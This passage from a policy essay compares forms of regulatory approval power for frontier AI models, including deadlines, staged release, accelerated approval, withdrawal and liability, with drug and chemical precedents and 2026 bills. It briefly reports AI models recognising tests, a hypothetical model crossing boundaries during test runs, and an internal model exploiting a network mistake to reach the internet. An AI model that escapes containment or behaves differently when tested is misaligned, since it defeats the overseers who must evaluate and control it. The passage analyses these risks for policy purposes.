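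The sign of r probably depends most on whom the rule covers. A rule that binds only the most careful developers in one country, and only when they release a model to the public, gives their rivals an advantage and doesn't restrict their internal use. A rule that covered every developer near the frontier, including their internal use of powerful models, would be more likely to slow the race. The American holds of 2026 were closer to the first kind, because they restricted new models from two American companies while anyone could still use Chinese models such as Kimi K2.7.

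## Choosing a form of approval power that reduces both errors

Besides deciding which developers to cover, a legislator must decide what a regulator may do to them and when. The first row of this table compares an open-ended veto with free release, and each of the other rows compares a different form of approval power with that veto.

| Form | Reduces | Increases | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
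| Open-ended veto | False approvals | False refusals, delay | Applications wait for years without a decision |
| Deadline, then automatic approval | Delay | False approvals | Many products pass without a finished review |
| Deadline, then automatic refusal | Open-ended waiting | False refusals | Refused products pass unchanged on a second try |
| Release in stages | Delay for early users, harm from each false approval | Exposure before the review ends | Problems appear only after general release |
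| Early approval, proof later | Delay, drug loss | False approvals | Follow-up studies run late |
| Free release, power to withdraw | False refusals, delay | Harm before withdrawal | Withdrawal comes long after the first warnings |
| Liability | False refusals, delay | Harm that nobody can trace or pay for | Victims can't prove their cases |
| Filed disclosure | False refusals, delay | Harm that nobody has the power to stop | Alarming filings have no consequences |

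### What happens when time runs out

An agency with an open-ended veto can refuse a product by never deciding. A deadline prevents this only if missing it has consequences. When the FDA misses a user-fee deadline, the main consequence is criticism, and even the wish to avoid that may have led it to rush some decisions. The law could instead make approval or refusal automatic when the agency misses a deadline.

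The United States used to approve new chemicals automatically. From 1976, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency stepped in. In 2016 Congress required the agency to reach a decision on every new chemical before a company could make it. Congressional auditors later found that the agency had met the 90-day deadline less than a tenth of the time between 2017 and 2022. The change stopped chemicals from passing without a decision, but companies waited longer.

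We can also use the earlier rule for a single product to choose the default. Automatic approval makes sense only if the share of dangerous products among those still under review at the deadline is below the rule's threshold, which was 25% for a moderate loss and 1% for a very large one. These products are probably the hardest cases, so a larger share of them will be dangerous than of applications overall. For AI, a reasonable compromise would be automatic approval for small updates to an approved model and automatic refusal for a model with dangerous new capabilities.

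Automatic approval and automatic refusal at the deadline can both be abused. A company that expects automatic approval can submit more paperwork than reviewers can read in time, and an official who wants a refusal can do nothing, so the law should require written reasons. It should also specify who can pause the deadline. Kelsey delayed thalidomide by repeatedly declaring Merrell's application incomplete, but an agency could use the same tactic against a good product.

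### Releasing to a few users first

A regulator can let a developer release a model to a few users at first and add more as evidence builds up, as in drug trials. A bad model then does less harm before anyone notices, and the people who most need a useful model can have it early. But a small group seldom reveals a rare problem. If a fault hurts one user in 10,000, a release to 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of exposing it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 people.

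Vetted users also behave differently from the public. A bank's security staff may discover that a model mishandles their files, but they won't ask it for help with a nerve agent. A limited release is therefore better at revealing accidents than misuse.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, give a theoretical reason to prefer stages to a tax on risky AI models. A tax equal to the expected harm would normally make a developer take that harm into account, but it fails in their analysis because people disagree about the risk and the regulator can't observe what developers expect. The best policy they find is to decide first whether an AI model can be released immediately or needs a limited trial, and then to use the results to release or withdraw it. That works only if the trial is informative. Since AI models often recognise artificial tests, a regulator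 may well learn more from real work by vetted users than from another artificial test.

Developers already use limited release for models that are good at hacking, such as Mythos and GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can give defenders of computer systems an advantage over attackers. The advantage disappears once attackers have an equally good model, so a regulator should widen access then.

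### The FDA's accelerated approval

Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company agrees to prove later that patients benefit. In *JAMA* in 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported on 46 cancer drug uses approved this way between 2013 and 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. For 20 of them (43%), a later trial had shown that patients lived longer or better. The FDA had given 29 full approval, at least nine of them without such proof. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven still had no final decision.

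The remaining 57% may still have been useful, because some trials had not finished and others measured only tumour growth. Patients with few other options also got the successful drugs earlier. But the failed drugs stayed on sale for years, although the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the study period. Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, won early approval in 2011. In 2019 a large trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

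Part of the problem is that companies have little reason to hurry once they can sell a drug, which also helps explain why they had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments for drugs approved in 2008. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirming trial be under way before it grants early approval. The expiring approvals that Lo and his colleagues suggested would put still more pressure on companies.

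Frontier AI would need conditions with much shorter deadlines. If a model lasts only 10 to 15 months, a condition that takes 3.6 years to enforce is worthless. A regulator could instead approve a model for 60 days and renew the approval only if the developer hands over its incident records and the results of agreed tests. This would work for faults that show up often in ordinary use, but not for a catastrophe that might happen once, because the first proof of the fault could be the catastrophe itself.

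### When approval beats withdrawal or liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) compares liability, withdrawal regulation (release is free, but the regulator can order a withdrawal) and authorisation (the regulator controls both launch and withdrawal).

In their model, a product is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. The company pays for tests before launch, and everyone sees the results, which gradually raise or lower the estimated chance that the product is good. After launch, ordinary use provides more evidence, but a bad product harms society in the meantime. An ideal planner would give up testing if the estimated chance fell to a low threshold, launch the product if it rose to a high one, and withdraw the product after launch if it fell to a threshold in between.

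The company earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so without rules it would launch immediately and never withdraw. Some of the benefit of a good product goes to other people rather than the company, and the best system depends on how much.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company earns 40 a month from either a good or a bad product. Society, including the company, gains 100 a month from a good product and loses 60 from a bad one. Since the company still earns 40 from a bad product, other people lose 100. If the company has to compensate them in full, it loses 60 a month, the same as society. But it gets only 40 of the 100 that a good product brings, so it gives up on promising products too early and withdraws products too readily.

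Cutting the penalty to 64 a month would reduce the company's loss to 24. Its gains and losses would then both be 40% of society's, so it would withdraw at the right time. But it would still pay the full cost of testing for 40% of the reward, so it would test too little. Under withdrawal regulation, the company keeps its 40 a month until the regulator removes the product, even if the product is bad. This makes testing more profitable, so the company does more of it. Authorisation lets the regulator stop a premature launch directly, without penalties that also discourage testing.

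If the company captures all the benefit of a good product, full liability works perfectly. As other people's share of the benefit grows, authorisation becomes more effective than liability, although combining the two works best while that share is moderate. When it is large, Henry and colleagues would drop liability. They would also set the standards for launch and withdrawal below the ideal level, because strict standards would discourage companies from testing.

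Frontier AI seems to belong in that last group, since the survey by Collis and Brynjolfsson put users' gains far above what AI companies earned. Taken literally, the model would then imply that a lenient approval regulator and no lawsuits is the best policy. But the model assumes that removing a product stops the harm, an assumption that fits a faulty chatbot much better than an epidemic. Henry and colleagues themselves note that harm that comes as a single event has already happened by the time a company would withdraw the product. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a related case, in which evidence arrives only after launch and undoing the launch is expensive. They work out when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision.

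The leniency result also calls for caution because Henry and colleagues support it partly by noting that real regulators are lenient. One of their examples is the aircraft certification system that approved the 737 MAX, so leniency may sometimes be a mistake rather than good policy. Their proposal to pay for testing is a better way to encourage it. If a government funded tests for dangerous capabilities, small developers would have less reason to drop good models, and the regulator could keep its standard high.

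Liability also has practical problems with AI. Lorica, who is sceptical of new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) how a court would separate a fault in a model from a mistake by the company that deployed it. He also doubts that insurers could price the risk with so little history. In October 2026 a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier to sue over AI harms, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Easier lawsuits would help with ordinary harms, where victims survive and developers can pay. Requiring developers to file disclosures is cheaper and delays nothing, but somebody else needs the power to act on what they file.

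### Bills in Congress

In September 2026, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give the government something close to approval power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions.

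The senators had not published any text or settled who would run the tests. If developers could release a model unless officials objected, the law would resemble the 1938 drug law more than the 1962 one. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

A bipartisan House bill from July relies on withdrawal and would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. At the other extreme, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A permanent ban amounts to refusing every model above a threshold,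 so its effect depends on where Congress sets the threshold and whether anyone can tell when a model crosses it.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, copies the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous germs. Within six months, federal agencies would publish hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers and check the safeguards while models were being built. Companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could face penalties if they knowingly hid serious risks. The proposal contains no general veto over releases, so its success would depend on what examiners could do if a developer refused to fix a problem.

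### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have begun to give outside evaluators access without a law requiring it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

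Evaluators who see a model during development can find a fault months before a release review would start, so they could lower the miss rate without adding delay. They are also much more likely than visitors to learn which incidents a company has left out. Warning signs would be a growing number of redactions, or a serious incident that evaluators learned about from the press.

But on-site inspectors can miss problems. The NRC's own inspectors at Davis-Besse did not find the hole in the reactor lid. Evaluators whose access depends on a company's agreement may also hesitate to offend it. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry-funded AI testing to the credit-rating agencies whose ratings lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It wants safety standards to be written with money from outside the industry, while developers pay for shared testing equipment. Federal examiners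 with a legal right of access would be more independent, but the government may not be able to hire enough people who understand the models.

### One model under three systems

In a hypothetical case, a developer has built a model that finds and exploits software flaws much better than any model on sale. The developer is sure of this because its staff can count the flaws. It is less sure that the model stays within its limits. The model crossed a boundary in a few test runs, but it had recognised some of those runs as tests. The regulator puts the chance of a serious loss-of-control fault at 2%.

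Under free release with a power to withdraw, criminals get the model on the same day as everyone else. The regulator can later cut off their access, but it can't take back the attacks they have already built. Under a closed three-month review, neither criminals nor defenders have the model. Reviewers confirm its hacking ability within days, then spend the rest of the time looking for the possible fault using much the same tests that left the developer unsure. Under staged release, security teams at banks, hospitals and software companies start fixing flaws immediately, while examiners look for the possible fault in records of real work.

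The next table gives the average value of each system, counting the risk of a fault but not of criminal use. All the numbers are invented. A safe model is worth 100 over its twelve-month life. Both kinds of review take three months and refuse 10% of safe models. The closed review catches 50% of faulty models, while the staged review catches 70% because its examiners also see real use. Early users in the staged review gain 10 during those three months, compared with 25 if everyone had the model. The regulator can shut the model down later under all three systems.

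| System | Harm builds up slowly, and a shutdown limits the loss to 1,000 | Sudden loss of 5,000 after general release | Sudden loss of 5,000 inside the company before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free release, power to withdraw | 78 | −2 | −2 |
| Closed review | 56 | 16 | −34 |
| Staged release | 70 | 46 | −24 |

Free release does best if a shutdown can contain the harm, and staged release does best if general release could cause a sudden disaster. Staged release would still beat the closed review in that case if it caught only half of the faulty models, but its advantage disappears if a few vetted users could set off the disaster. In the last column, both reviews reduce the benefit without preventing any of the harm.

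A regulator deciding on a real model would therefore have to consider how its worst failure would unfold as well as how likely it is. This model's hacking skills are another argument for stages, unless criminals already have something as good.

### Where control would have to come earlier

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides its safeguards between research, use inside the company and release to customers. A release gate covers only the third. It can't stop an attack by agents during testing, the theft of an unreleased model, or a developer's use of a faulty model to build the next one. It also can't recall a model whose files the public has already copied, or bind a developer in a country without the rule.

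Control over testing would have to apply to the computers used to train and test models. A law could require developers to isolate those systems from the internet, monitor their agents and report serious incidents. Lorica finds such rules the least controversial of the current proposals. He notes that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network mistake to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. These rules would delay few good models, so they are worth having even if the risk of catastrophe is small.

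Controlling internal use would require a decision before a company gave a new model access to its research tools. An embedded examiner could make that decision, or at least see the evidence for it. Under another proposal, a developer could use a model for its own research only after three to nine months of public use. Lorica doubts that public use would reveal what a model might do with a laboratory's training systems. The rule would also expose the public first, which makes little sense if the model might be dangerous.

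A regulator could go further and require approval before a large training run. With no finished model to test, the regulator would have trouble telling a dangerous model from a safe one. If it refused approval, no one would find out which kind the model would have been. It could judge more reliably whether the developer could contain the model and protect it from theft.

Regulators' last chance to control a model that anyone can download is before its files are published. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's rules, including weak safeguards for irreversible release and weak controls on training and internal use. Most leading developers, however, are in the United States and China. Britain can keep their models out of its own market, but it would need an agreement with those governments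 to have any say over how developers there train and use them.
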